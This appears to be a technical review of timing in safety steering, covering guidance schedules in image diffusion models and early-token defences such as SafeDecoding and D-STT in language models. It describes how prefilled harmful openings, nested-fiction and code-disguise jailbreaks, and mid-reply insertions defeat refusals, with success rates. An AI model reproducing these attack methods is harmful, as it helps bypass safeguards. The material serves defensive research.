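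Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first illustrated the harm with a toy example. The data are single numbers, and those that belong to the label form two separate clusters. The denoisers are mathematically perfect, so any error comes from guidance itself. With a weight of 6 at every noise level, guidance pushed the samples outside the range of the data early on, and one of the two clusters almost disappeared. When they switched guidance off at high noise levels, both clusters came back. Switching it off at low noise levels as well changed little. Perfect denoisers need no guidance, so the example can show only the damage it does. The benefits appear only with real networks, which make mistakes that guidance helps to hide.

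The main experiment used EDM2-XXL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that generates ImageNet pictures at 512 × 512 pixels. With constant guidance, its best FID was 1.81, a record at the time. With guidance at only 6 of the 32 steps, FID fell to 1.40. According to the sampler's step formula, those were steps 18 to 23, so the model ran without guidance for more than half the steps and again at the end. The best guidance weight was 2.0 for the six-step schedule and 1.2 for the constant one.

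Two other models also improved. A version of EDM2 with 280 million parameters went from 2.23 to 1.68, a better score than the much larger model got with constant guidance. DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model with a different architecture, went from 3.04 to 2.40 with guidance at 75 of 250 steps.

The comparison is fair in that both schedules used the best weight a search found. The window has two extra settings, though, and the search chose them to minimise the same FID that the paper reports. But the improvement is large, and it also appeared on a second distance measure, which compares the images using a different network. That distance fell from 33.09 to 29.16. The best window for the second measure covered noisier steps, 14 to 20, so the best schedule depends on the measure of quality even for a single model.

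Most of the gain came from more varied images. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover, and precision measures how many generated images look realistic. Compared with constant guidance, the window improved recall with little change in precision. Consistent with this, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw that strong guidance at high noise levels pushed the images for each prompt towards a handful of "template images".

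They also tried to measure each step's effect by switching guidance on or off at one step at a time. These tests consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that it builds up over consecutive steps, much like the "oversteering" that Belitsky and colleagues describe in language models. A developer therefore cannot design a schedule by testing steps individually and adding up the results, and has to test switching guidance on and off for whole blocks of steps instead.

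The middle window also reduces computation by 41%, from 64 network evaluations to 38. The sampler in these experiments calls the network twice at nearly every step to improve accuracy, which roughly doubles both totals but leaves the ratio almost unchanged. Some developers use a smaller network for the unconditional prediction, which reduces the saving. If that network needs a tenth as much computation, the window saves only about 7%.

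For Stable Diffusion XL, which generates pictures from text, the useful window was wider. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues guided half the steps, leaving out the first 10 and the last 6 of 32, and reported a speed-up of more than 20%. They chose this window by eye, so the evidence is weaker than for ImageNet. In their pictures, starting guidance too early led to simple layouts and garish colours, and starting it too late led to clutter and dull colours.

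A developer can find a good window without a full search. The lower limit has little effect on the result, so the developer can set it to zero, find the best upper limit, and then raise the lower limit until quality starts to drop. Scoring 5,000 pictures instead of 50,000 is enough for a first pass. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues halved or doubled the number of steps, the best window for the smaller EDM2 model stayed the same, but the best window varied considerably between models.

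### Guiding early and then stopping

*Adaptive Guidance* (Castillo, Kohler and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers used a search procedure to choose between guided, conditional and unconditional predictions at each of 20 steps. It favoured guidance at the start and used it less as the picture became clearer. The resulting rule is to guide every step until the conditional and unconditional predictions point in almost the same direction, then use the conditional prediction alone.

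On a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the rule cut the average number of network evaluations from 40 to 29.6. The percentage of time saved was smaller, at 15–22% depending on the model and hardware. Five trained annotators compared the results on 1,000 prompts, and the majority preferred the early schedule 498 times and constant guidance 502 times. Image quality fell significantly when guidance stopped after the first 5 of 20 steps.

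The two groups disagree about the early steps mostly because they had different goals. Castillo and colleagues looked for a schedule that uses less computation than constant guidance but produces the same picture. If constant guidance pushes every picture towards a template, a schedule that reproduces its pictures must do the same. A schedule without early guidance would produce a different picture and score badly, even if people preferred that picture. Their experiments therefore show that early guidance determines the layout, but not that the resulting layout is the best one. Both groups agree that late guidance can be dropped.

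The stopping rule does not work on every model. Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2025), in *How Much To Guide*, found that in several public models the two predictions are similar almost from the start, and that in many the similarity does not rise steadily. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rule mostly switched guidance off at the first step, whatever threshold they tried between 0.9 and 0.9999, and FID worsened from 53 to 74.

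Zhang and colleagues instead guide a fixed share of the steps and then stop. They tested this on four models with 4,000 pictures per setting. Such small samples raise FID, so these FID scores are not comparable with the ImageNet results above. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Model | FID: all steps / first 50% / first 30% | CLIP score: all steps / first 50% / first 30% |
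|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 58.5 / 58.5 / 58.3 | 26.1 / 26.0 / 25.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.8 / 54.0 / 54.2 | 26.0 / 25.7 / 25.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 53.0 / 53.1 / 52.6 | 25.5 / 25.1 / 24.3 |
| PixArt-Σ | 63.9 / 62.6 / 64.0 | 25.8 / 25.5 / 24.4 |

FID hardly changed when guidance stopped early. Stopping halfway saved about a fifth of the running time, and stopping after 30% of the steps saved between a quarter and a third. But the images matched the prompt less closely on every model, and the match got worse the sooner guidance stopped. A developer who looked only at FID would miss this loss.

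These results also show, roughly, that prompt guidance keeps most but not all of its effect after it is switched off. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the failed stopping rule applied almost no guidance and had a CLIP score of 21.1, compared with 25.5 for guidance at every step. Guiding only the first half of the steps preserved about 89% of the gain from guiding every step, and guiding only the first 30% preserved about 73%.

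In Zhang and colleagues' results, stronger early guidance matched or nearly matched the CLIP score of constant guidance on two models, but with worse image quality, measured as a higher FID. On Stable Diffusion XL, a weight of 15 on the first 30% of steps gave the same CLIP score as a weight of 7 on all of them, 26.02, but FID was 55.5 instead of 53.8. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a weight of 15 on the first half of the steps came within 0.04 of the CLIP score for constant guidance at 7, but FID rose from 53.0 to 57.8. The early schedule was faster in both cases. On Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt-Σ, the heavier weight lowered both quality and prompt match, so no match was possible. Only two weights were tested, and a milder increase might do better.

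### Raising the weight over time

Instead of switching guidance on and off, a developer can change its strength gradually. Wang, Dufour and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers*, compared six shapes with constant guidance on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled pictures. They scaled every schedule to apply the same total amount of guidance. The simplest rising schedule runs from zero to twice the constant weight:

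w(t) = 2 × (1 − t/T) × w

where t counts down from T at the start of generation to 0 at the end, and w is on Ho and Salimans's scale, which starts at 0. Both rising schedules clearly beat constant guidance, and both falling ones did clearly worse. This is the most direct evidence against front-loading guidance in image generators, because the total was equal and only the timing differed.

Rising guidance schedules also helped with text prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they improved FID by up to 17% over constant guidance at the default weight and slightly improved the match to the prompt. In a user study, over 60% of participants found their pictures more realistic and better matched to the prompt, and about 80% found them more varied. At very low guidance levels, however, constant guidance had the better FID.

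Too little guidance at the start also causes failures. Wang and colleagues show generated images of people with three legs, four-legged animals with five, and objects in impossible positions. The early steps determine the picture's structure, and very weak guidance then can leave it wrong. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by setting a minimum guidance weight for the schedule. On Stable Diffusion XL, the best minimum lowered FID to 18.2, from 24.9 under constant guidance. But the best minimum was 2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 4 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.5 for Stable Diffusion 3, so it needs tuning for each model. For anyone unwilling to run that search, they recommend a plain linear increase, which needs no such tuning. Unlike guiding only the middle steps, a linear increase saves no computation.

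Studies disagree about whether guidance is needed in the last steps. When Wang and colleagues removed guidance from short stretches of sampling on CIFAR-10, removing it early improved FID and removing it late made FID much worse. A schedule that peaked in the middle did slightly worse than a constant one. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, Castillo and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all found that larger models could do without late guidance. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels and contain little fine detail, so the results from larger models are probably more informative, but a developer should test the effect of removing late guidance before doing so.

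### Why strong early guidance reduces variety

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) offer an explanation for these results in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*. They analyse prompts that allow several distinct kinds of picture, and model those pictures as a mixture of bell curves. For example, 70% of bathroom photographs might show a large window and 30% might not.

At the start, noise hides the difference between the two kinds, so the network can only steer towards their weighted average, which lies closer to the bathrooms with windows. Guidance pulls the picture towards an exaggerated version of that average, and a larger guidance weight pulls harder. As the noise clears, each picture settles into one kind. Jin and colleagues prove that, for a mixture of two kinds, a region leading to the rarer kind exists at any guidance weight. But the early pull has left few pictures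 in that region. In the final stage, guidance removes small differences in texture, pose and detail between pictures of the same kind.

The damage from early guidance therefore lasts, as do its benefits. If early guidance moves a picture away from the rarer kind, turning guidance off later does not move it back.

Jin and colleagues checked both predictions on image models. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", high early guidance produced mostly large windows and cool colours, while low early guidance produced more varied rooms. To test the late steps, they added slightly different noise to copies of a half-finished picture and then finished generating each one. The finished copies differed by a mean squared error of 0.0025 when late guidance was high and 0.0103 when it was low.

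They then compared constant guidance, guidance only in a middle window, and guidance that rises to a peak in the middle and then falls. The ImageReward model estimates how much people would like a picture. The scores below come from runs with a budget of ten network evaluations.

| Peak or constant weight | FID: constant / window / rise and fall | ImageReward: constant / window / rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
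| 3 | 28.3 / 30.5 / 27.9 | 0.89 / 0.60 / 0.86 |
| 5 | 29.3 / 28.2 / 27.7 | 0.81 / 0.69 / 0.94 |
| 7 | 32.9 / 27.9 / 28.5 | 0.55 / 0.73 / 0.95 |
| 9 | 39.0 / 28.4 / 30.3 | 0.22 / 0.72 / 0.93 |

At a weight of 9 the window does far better than constant guidance, but that weight damages constant guidance so badly that few developers would use it. With each schedule at its best weight, the FID scores are close, at 28.3 for constant guidance, 27.9 for the window and 27.7 for the rise and fall. The window's best ImageReward score is well below that of constant guidance, 0.73 against 0.89, and the rise and fall is slightly ahead of both. So the large gain that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found on ImageNet does not necessarily carry over to text prompts. The more dependable benefit is that a schedule with weak early guidance still works when someone sets the weight too high.

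### Masked diffusion

Masked diffusion models work with tokens instead of noisy pixels. They start with every token hidden and reveal a few at a time until the picture or text is complete. A revealed token stays as it is, so these models, like language models, cannot revise early choices.

Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion*, worked out exactly what a guidance schedule does for two tokens. They divided the run into three equal parts, each with its own guidance weight. In one third of cases, the model reveals both tokens in the same part, and a single weight governs the result. In the other two thirds, it reveals them in different parts, so the earlier weight governs the choice of the first token and the later weight governs the second given the first. In their toy examples, the combined result mostly resembled the distribution produced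 by the later weight. They concluded that guidance should be low at the start and higher in the middle and at the end.

They tested this on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels with 10,000 images per setting. Rising schedules improved FID and falling schedules consistently worsened it, as Wang and colleagues had found for ordinary diffusion. A gradual rise also reached a lower FID than an abrupt start. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had found no benefit from smoothing the edges of their window, so the benefit of a gradual rise may depend on the type of model.

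Rojas and colleagues also found a separate fault in the usual way of guiding masked models. Guidance was meant to change which tokens the model reveals, but it also changed how quickly it revealed them. Strong guidance could reveal too many tokens at once near the start, when the model has little context for choosing them. A one-line correction removed this effect and improved results for images. It also improved an 8-billion-parameter text model's scores on mathematics problems at every guidance strength tested. But the schedule experiments covered only images, so they do not show whether rising guidance suits text.

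More recent work tries to compute the schedule instead of choosing its shape by hand. *Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control* describes existing schedules as largely heuristic and adjusts the guidance weight during generation. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) also optimises a weight that changes over time. For safety, the main difficulty with such methods will be choosing the objective, because a schedule optimised for image quality is not designed to block unsafe images.

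### Safety guidance

The simplest form of safety guidance is a negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain. The program puts the prediction for the negative prompt in place of the unconditional one:

guided prediction = negative + w × (conditional − negative)

With "nudity" as the negative prompt, each guided step moves the picture towards the user's request and away from nudity. The negative prompt needs no extra computing because each guided step already makes two predictions.

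Relying on the negative prompt for safety also ties safety to the guidance schedule. When guidance is off (w = 1), the negative terms cancel and the negative prompt has no effect. A developer who adopts the middle window for Stable Diffusion XL to get more varied pictures therefore also disables the negative prompt for the first 10 steps, when the layout is forming, and for the last 6. FID and the CLIP score would not reveal this, so any change to the guidance schedule calls for a new safety test. Castillo and colleagues point out that guidance distillation, a speed-up that trains a network to imitate guided predictions in one evaluation, cannot handle negative prompts that change from one request to the next.

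Early stopping seems compatible with negative prompts. Castillo and colleagues report on their project page that, with negative prompts, their early schedule gave similar results to constant guidance. This is encouraging for content that depends on layout, but similarity between images doesn't measure how many are unsafe.

Three methods designed for safety take different approaches to timing. Safe Latent Diffusion, introduced by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues in 2022, adds a third prediction based on a list of unsafe concepts. Where the prompt is pulling the picture towards those concepts, the method subtracts a safety term:

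guided prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional − safety term)

During a warm-up period, the first steps run without this safety term, so the picture can form its general layout before steering begins. A longer warm-up preserves more of the original picture but gives unsafe content more time to become part of it.

SAFREE, which Jaehong Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the opposite order. It removes the parts of the prompt's internal representation that point towards unsafe concepts, uses the filtered version for the early steps, and then returns to the original. If filtering changes the prompt a lot, the prompt was probably a request for something unsafe, so the filter stays on for more steps than it would for a harmless prompt, which changes little.

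Mingyu Kim and colleagues' 2025 safe denoiser uses a collection of unsafe images instead of a list of words. At each step within a chosen time window, it estimates the direction in which those images would pull the picture and steers it the opposite way. Outside the window, the model runs normally.

The published safety scores of these methods cannot show which timing is best, because the methods also differ in what they steer away from and how strongly.

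### What carries over to safety

Layout and large objects appear early in image generation and fine detail appears late, and this order should hold whatever the purpose of the guidance. If the unsafe content is a large part of the scene, such as a naked body, safety guidance that starts after the layout has formed will have to undo that layout. Small details such as blood or a printed slogan may appear later, so guidance applied only in the early steps could miss them. The finding that the harm from guidance builds up over consecutive steps should also apply to safety guidance, since the harm comes from repeatedly moving the picture away from where the model would have taken it.

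The effect of safety guidance is less likely to persist after the guidance stops than the effect of ordinary guidance. After ordinary guidance stops, the prompt remains in the conditional prediction and still moves the image towards the same goal, though less strongly. The prompt also remains after safety guidance stops, but it may call for the unsafe content that the guidance was meant to prevent.

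Zhang and colleagues stopped guidance partway through generation, then either kept the prompt or removed it for the remaining steps. On PixArt-Σ with guidance at the first 30% of steps, the CLIP score was 24.4 with the prompt and 19.8 without it, and FID was 64 with the prompt and 85 without. Removing the prompt lowered the CLIP score less on the other three models, by 0.4 to 0.9 points. This suggests that early guidance seems to persist partly because the prompt still influences the later steps. Safety steering that stops early has no such support, and an unsafe prompt would work against it.

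The case against early guidance does not fully apply to safety steering either. The main drawback of early guidance is lost variety, which matters for a harmless request but hardly at all for a picture that the developer wants to prevent. Starting too late is also a more serious mistake for safety than for quality, because it may let an unsafe picture through rather than just produce a cluttered one.

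Safety guidance also depends on how well the model recognises what it should avoid. Zhao and Schwing found that the classifier behind the guidance largely determines the result, and that a misleading one can make the pictures arbitrarily bad. Guidance based on a vague unsafe concept may alter harmless pictures of beaches or hospitals and still miss the content it was meant to catch, and changing when guidance is applied will not fix that.

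None of the timing experiments on quality counted unsafe pictures, so a developer has to run that test separately. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' search can be adapted for it:

1. Start with the safety push at every step, and find the lowest strength that brings unsafe pictures below the acceptable rate on a set of harmful prompts.
2. Remove the push from the last steps in blocks, and stop when the unsafe rate rises.
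3. Delay the start in the same way, readjusting the strength each time.
4. On harmless prompts, compare FID, prompt match, variety and running time for the schedules that still meet the target.

FID should be used only in the last step, because steering is meant to change the picture on harmful prompts. The harmful prompts should include requests for small details as well as whole scenes, since steering may need to end at different points for the two. People should also look at some of the pictures. Over-saturated colours and repeated layouts suggest too much early guidance, and extra limbs suggest too little.

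Until such a test is available, the safer default is to apply the safety push from the first step and cut it back only at the end to save computation. For picture quality, the developer can use a separate guidance term that starts weaker. If the early safety push makes harmless pictures too uniform, applying it only to prompts that look risky, as SAFREE does in part, makes more sense than delaying it for every prompt.

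## Text: steering only the first few tokens of a reply

Safety training changes how a language model's reply opens far more than how it continues. A reply that opens as a refusal usually stays one, so steering only the first one or two tokens may be enough. This is also a weakness, because anyone who can change the first words can often change the whole reply.

### Why the opening matters

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base models, which had no safety training. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer, and at each token of the answer they measured how much the two versions' predictions for the next token differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after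 that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

Qi and colleagues then tested whether a refusal opening is enough by itself. They gave the base models the first words of a refusal and let them write the rest of the reply.

| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama 2 base | Harmful replies, Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
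| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These models had never learned to refuse, but their training on ordinary text was enough for them to continue a refusal once it had started. The effect comes from the words already in the reply, so it persists even if a service recomputes the key-value cache from the text.

Training helps explain the pattern. People who write example answers don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that training would penalize.

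Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a more general explanation. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. After "I cannot fulfill", even a base model predicts the rest of a typical refusal fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it little. They prove that if the model already gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction, which governs how far a training step can move it, is smaller than C × √(2ε), where C is a constant. At a probability of 0.99, the limit is 0.14 × C. At 0.5 it is C, which is too loose to be useful. Real text allows many wordings, and they regard probabilities of around 0.5 as high, so the theorem describes an idealised case. Their measurements on two Llama base models support the general idea, because the probability of the correct next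 token rose sharply after the first few positions.

Attackers can also exploit this dependence on the opening. When Qi and colleagues started the reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 produced harmful content in 42% of cases, rising to 57% with forty tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, where 25 harmful tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

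Steering only the first token offers no protection when an attacker writes the start of the model's reply, because the attacker has already chosen that token. A provider can prevent this by not letting users write any of the reply, but someone who releases the model's weights can't enforce that restriction.

### SafeDecoding: steering the first two tokens

SafeDecoding, which Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, introduced, was an early attempt to use this pattern for defence. They had noticed that when a jailbreak works, words such as "Sorry" are usually still among the model's likelier first tokens. They just rank below "Sure". The method raises their probability in four steps:

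1. Make an expert model. The developer has the original model answer 36 harmful requests twice each, keeps the answers that GPT-4 judges to be refusals, and trains a copy of the model on them. This takes less than a minute.
2. Find the tokens that both models consider likely. The program ranks the possible next tokens for each model and works down both lists until they have at least five tokens in common. The next token must come from this shared set.
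3. Mix the two models' probabilities for each token in the set, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
4. Choose a token, repeat the process for the second token, and let the original model write the rest.

The mixing formula is

new probability = p + α × (p′ − p)

where p is the original model's probability and p′ is the expert's. It has the same form as classifier-free guidance. At α = 1 the result is the expert's own probability, and at the recommended α = 3 the program extrapolates well past it.

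Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "I" 0.30, while the expert gives each of them 0.45. The formula turns these into 0.15 for "Sure" and 0.75 for "I", making "I" five times as likely as "Sure" even though the expert gives them equal probability. On a harmless request, the two models usually give similar probabilities for how to start, so p′ − p is close to zero and little changes.

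The shared set is meant to protect quality. The original model's list contributes tokens that fit the request, and the expert's list contributes safe ones. If the set is too small, the replies become less varied and less helpful.

Xu and colleagues stop steering after two tokens because they expect steering at every token to make the model too cautious and too slow. In their tests on Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, attacks succeeded less often as they steered more tokens, with little further gain beyond two. They report only safety results for this comparison, not helpfulness, so it doesn't show how much steering more tokens would have reduced quality.

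The two-token version had only small downsides. MT-Bench rates how well a model follows instructions on a scale of 1 to 10. In Just-Eval, GPT-4 rates replies to 800 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and depth.

| Model and defence | MT-Bench | Just-Eval average | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, undefended | 6.70 | 4.344 | 1.00× |
| Vicuna, SafeDecoding | 6.63 | 4.296 | 1.07× |
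| Vicuna, expert model alone | 3.46 | 3.203 | not reported |
| Llama 2, undefended | 6.38 | 4.445 | 1.00× |
| Llama 2, SafeDecoding | 6.07 | 4.320 | 1.03× |

SafeDecoding reduced the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna from between 40% and 100% to at most 9%.

Using the expert model alone for the whole reply is the closest thing in the paper to continuous steering, since it amounts to setting α = 1 at every token and dropping the shared set. The expert model lost almost half of the MT-Bench score and was slightly less safe than SafeDecoding on the four attacks that Xu and colleagues compared. Much of the loss came from refusing harmless requests. SafeDecoding switches back to the original model at the third token, and that model can still turn an opening such as "I" into a helpful answer. The comparison is good evidence for stopping steering early, but it isn't a clean test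 of timing, because the strength and the set of allowed tokens changed too.

SafeDecoding also needs a model that can already refuse, because it steers only the first two tokens and the model has to complete the refusal without it. In one test, Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without the usual safety restrictions, still complied with 66% of plainly worded harmful requests when using SafeDecoding, down from 90%. One type of jailbreak continued to succeed every time.

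### Refusals that reverse partway

Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 250 replies, about one in eight, first refused a harmful request and then agreed to it, although they call such cases rare. We should expect late failures like these when the effect of early steering wears off.

The success rates above come from counting refusal phrases, so they miss these replies. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate each reply's harmfulness from 1 (harmless) to 5. On Guanaco, another 7-billion-parameter model, a jailbreak based on nested fiction succeeded only 2% of the time by the phrase count, yet the average harm score was 2.54. Even if the 2% all scored 5, the rest would average about 2.5. Reversed refusals would produce this gap, though evasive or partly harmful replies could also contribute. A developer who sees a low success rate and a harm score well above 1 should read the full replies before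 trusting either number.

### Fixing only one token

Gu and colleagues call their one-token method D-STT, short for "decoding safety trigger tokens". Unlike SafeDecoding, it needs no expert model or mixing. It usually forces the token "I".

The word "I" seems too neutral to make a model refuse, so Gu and colleagues tested whether any fixed opening would work. Against a jailbreak in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, forcing Vicuna's replies to start with "Hi" lowered the success rate from 88% to 46%, while "I" lowered it to 6%. On Llama 2, "Hi" left the rate at 18% and "I" lowered it to zero. Disrupting the attacker's preferred opening therefore helps somewhat on Vicuna, but across the two models most of the protection comes from using the word that begins the model's own refusals.

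They also measured the effect of having the program set more of the refusal's opening in advance, which is one of the few direct tests of how the alignment tax grows with the length of early steering.

| Tokens fixed on Llama 2 | Fall in Just-Eval score | Change in safety compared with one token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | – |
| 2 | 11.1% | none |
| 4 | 23.5% | about 3% better |

The jump makes sense because a reply that starts with "I" can continue as "I'm glad you asked", while one that starts with "I cannot" is unlikely to become a helpful answer. The result applies to forcing fixed words on every request, including harmless ones. Other methods that act on four tokens may not have as large an alignment tax, since SafeDecoding, for example, changes the probabilities only where its two models disagree.

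The one-token version can fail because "I" can also open a harmful answer. In one failure on Vicuna, the attacker disguised the request as code to complete. The model began "I have enhanced the code" and then described the attack. On that type of jailbreak, D-STT still failed 46% of the time on Vicuna and 38% on Qwen2.5, a newer model of about the same size.

Gu and colleagues also tested an attack by someone who knows that the first token will be "I" and searches for a string of characters that makes the model continue with "am happy to help". None of the 20 attempts succeeded. In one example, Llama 2 wrote "I'm happy to help!" but then refused. The test was much weaker for the other three models because the strings were built for Llama 2.

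To look for reversed refusals, two people read 50 replies per model that the phrase count had classed as safe, and found no harmful continuations. That is encouraging, but with only 50 replies per model, the true rate could still be several per cent. Some of GPT-4's harm scores are less reassuring. On Qwen2.5, one set of jailbreak templates succeeded only 4% of the time but had an average harm score of 1.76, which means GPT-4 rated some replies that counted as refusals as at least somewhat harmful.

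### Comparing one, two and thirty tokens

Gu and colleagues compared D-STT with SafeDecoding and with alignment-enhanced decoding (AED), a method from Liu, Zhou and colleagues' *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (2024). In their main safety and timing tests, Liu and colleagues applied AED only to the first 30 tokens, which makes it a long version of early steering in those tests rather than continuous steering.

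AED computes two sets of scores for each next token. One is the model's normal scores, and the other comes from showing the model only its own reply so far, without the user's request. Removing the request also removes the jailbreak. The program then combines them:

combined score = (1 − c) × normal score + c × score without the request

The weight c lies between 0 and 1 and is recalculated at each token. It rises when the model has an unusually large number of plausible next tokens, which often happens during a jailbreak because "Sure" and "Sorry" are both plausible. In one example on Llama 2, the first token had 18 candidates under attack, compared with two after a simple greeting. On ordinary requests, c should stay low and change the reply very little.

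The table shows the comparison on Llama 2, with attack figures averaged over eight kinds of jailbreak. The comparison includes a written reminder in the prompt to answer responsibly, which requires no change to how the model picks tokens.

| Defence | Tokens steered | Just-Eval average | Time per token | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.112 | 1.00× | 11.0% |
| D-STT | 1 | 4.052 | 1.02× | 1.0% |
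| SafeDecoding | 2 | 3.562 | 1.06× | 2.5% |
| AED | 30 in its own paper | 3.752 | 6.94× | 9.5% |
| Written reminder | prompt only | 4.044 | 1.01× | 6.3% |

D-STT does best on this model, but the table can't show that steering fewer tokens is better, because the methods also differ in how they choose tokens and how strongly they steer. If only the length of steering mattered, AED would have lost more quality than SafeDecoding, but it lost less. The defences also reach different levels of safety, so the table doesn't compare their quality loss at equal safety.

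The ranking also changes with the model. On Vicuna, AED was the safest of the three, with an average attack success rate of about 2%, compared with 8% for D-STT, 15% for SafeDecoding and 79% without a defence. The Just-Eval comparison covers only Llama 2, so it doesn't show how much AED's extra protection lowered the quality of Vicuna's replies.

Two of the figures conflict with those in the papers that introduced the methods. Xu and colleagues found that Llama 2's Just-Eval score fell by about 3% when they added SafeDecoding, while Gu and colleagues found that it fell by 13%. Their scores for the model without a defense also differ, so the two groups evidently ran or judged the benchmark differently.

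The gap in AED's running time is larger. Liu and colleagues report 1.04 times the normal time per token, while the table gives 6.94 times. Gu and colleagues do not state how many tokens they let AED steer. But even if AED computes a second set of scores at every token, the work should only roughly double, provided the program stores past results for both. The sevenfold slowdown is probably partly due to the implementation, such as recomputing the whole text at every step. A developer considering AED should time it on their own system before ruling it out.

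### The cost on code and harmless requests

Gu and colleagues say that D-STT causes an extremely marginal loss on coding and mathematics. Their results support this for mathematics but not for code. In HumanEval, a model completes short Python functions, and XSTest consists of 250 safe requests that contain alarming words. The table gives each score without and with D-STT.

| Model | HumanEval solved | GSM8K correct | XSTest refused |
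|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 14.0% → 12.2% | 20.0% → 20.0% | 41.2% → 42.4% |
| Vicuna | 16.5% → 14.6% | 16.5% → 15.0% | 34.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 71.95% → 63.41% | 87.5% → 87.5% | 2.0% → 4.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 58.5% → 51.8% | 75.0% → 75.0% | 12.0% → 20.8% |

Qwen2.5 lost 8.5 percentage points on code, about one in eight of the problems it could solve before. All four models got worse. These scores already include a clean-up step that removes the introductory sentence or extracts the code from the reply, because the program will not run with that sentence in front of it. The same problem affects any task with a strict format, such as producing data for another program to read.

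D-STT barely reduced math performance, probably because a worked solution can easily begin with "I". A developer who tested it only on GSM8K would see no loss in three of the four models.

The effect on harmless requests also depends on the model. Refusals on XSTest rose by one or two percentage points on three models but by 8.8 points on Gemma 2, or 22 more of the 250 safe requests. On a second set of 100 sensitive but safe requests, refusals rose by at most two points. The models with the biggest losses on code, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, are newer and more capable, so the average for Llama 2 poorly predicts what a current model would lose.

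D-STT may also work less well on current models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may have decided whether to comply before it reaches the first visible word, so forcing "I" at that point could come too late. Gu and colleagues found that refusals from several newer systems, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, always started with "I", but they tested the defence only on the four older models, none of which writes out its reasoning first.

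For conversational replies from a safety-trained model, fixing one opening token is a reasonable first choice because it takes little compute and is easy to remove. For code and structured data, the developer should either leave the opening unchanged or fix it only when the request looks suspicious.

### Protecting the rest of the reply

Training a model to recover later in a reply can make it less dependent on the opening. This changes the weights, so it isn't steering, but it affects how much early steering has to accomplish. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples in which a reply starts to help with a harmful request and then breaks off to refuse. After this training, attacks that began the model's reply with forty harmful tokens succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to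 49.5%.

The gain shrinks when the harmful text appears later in the reply. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and had the model continue from there. This attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on two safety-trained models. They then compared three kinds of further training on Llama 2. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with 25 and with 100 tokens of harmful text.

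| Training examples | Harmful text at a random point | Harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 77% / 86% | 75% / 84% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 18% / 34% | 4% / 21% |
| Refusals after harmful text at any point | 3% / 6% | 7% / 21% |

Training on harmful openings helped most against harmful openings, and every defence weakened as the harmful text grew longer. An ordinary user can't insert words into the middle of a model's reply, so the attack is mainly a concern where users control the software. It still shows that a well-steered opening doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing for the rest of the reply.

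Other recent training methods spread the protection more widely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, compared with a standard method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the decision early but moves it ahead of the reply, so the model assesses the request, commits to a decision, and only then answers. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction, so anyone able to edit it can still use it to attack the model. The training also made the reply itself more resistant.

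A developer who can't retrain the model can check the reply while the model writes it. Zhang and colleagues do this with the markers that normally tell a chat model to begin its turn. At regular intervals, the program copies the conversation and adds those markers after the text so far. In the simpler version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens as if starting a new reply. If they contain a refusal, the program stops the original reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original reply continues. This works because safety training has the most effect at the opening of a reply, and the markers recreate that opening at any point in the text.

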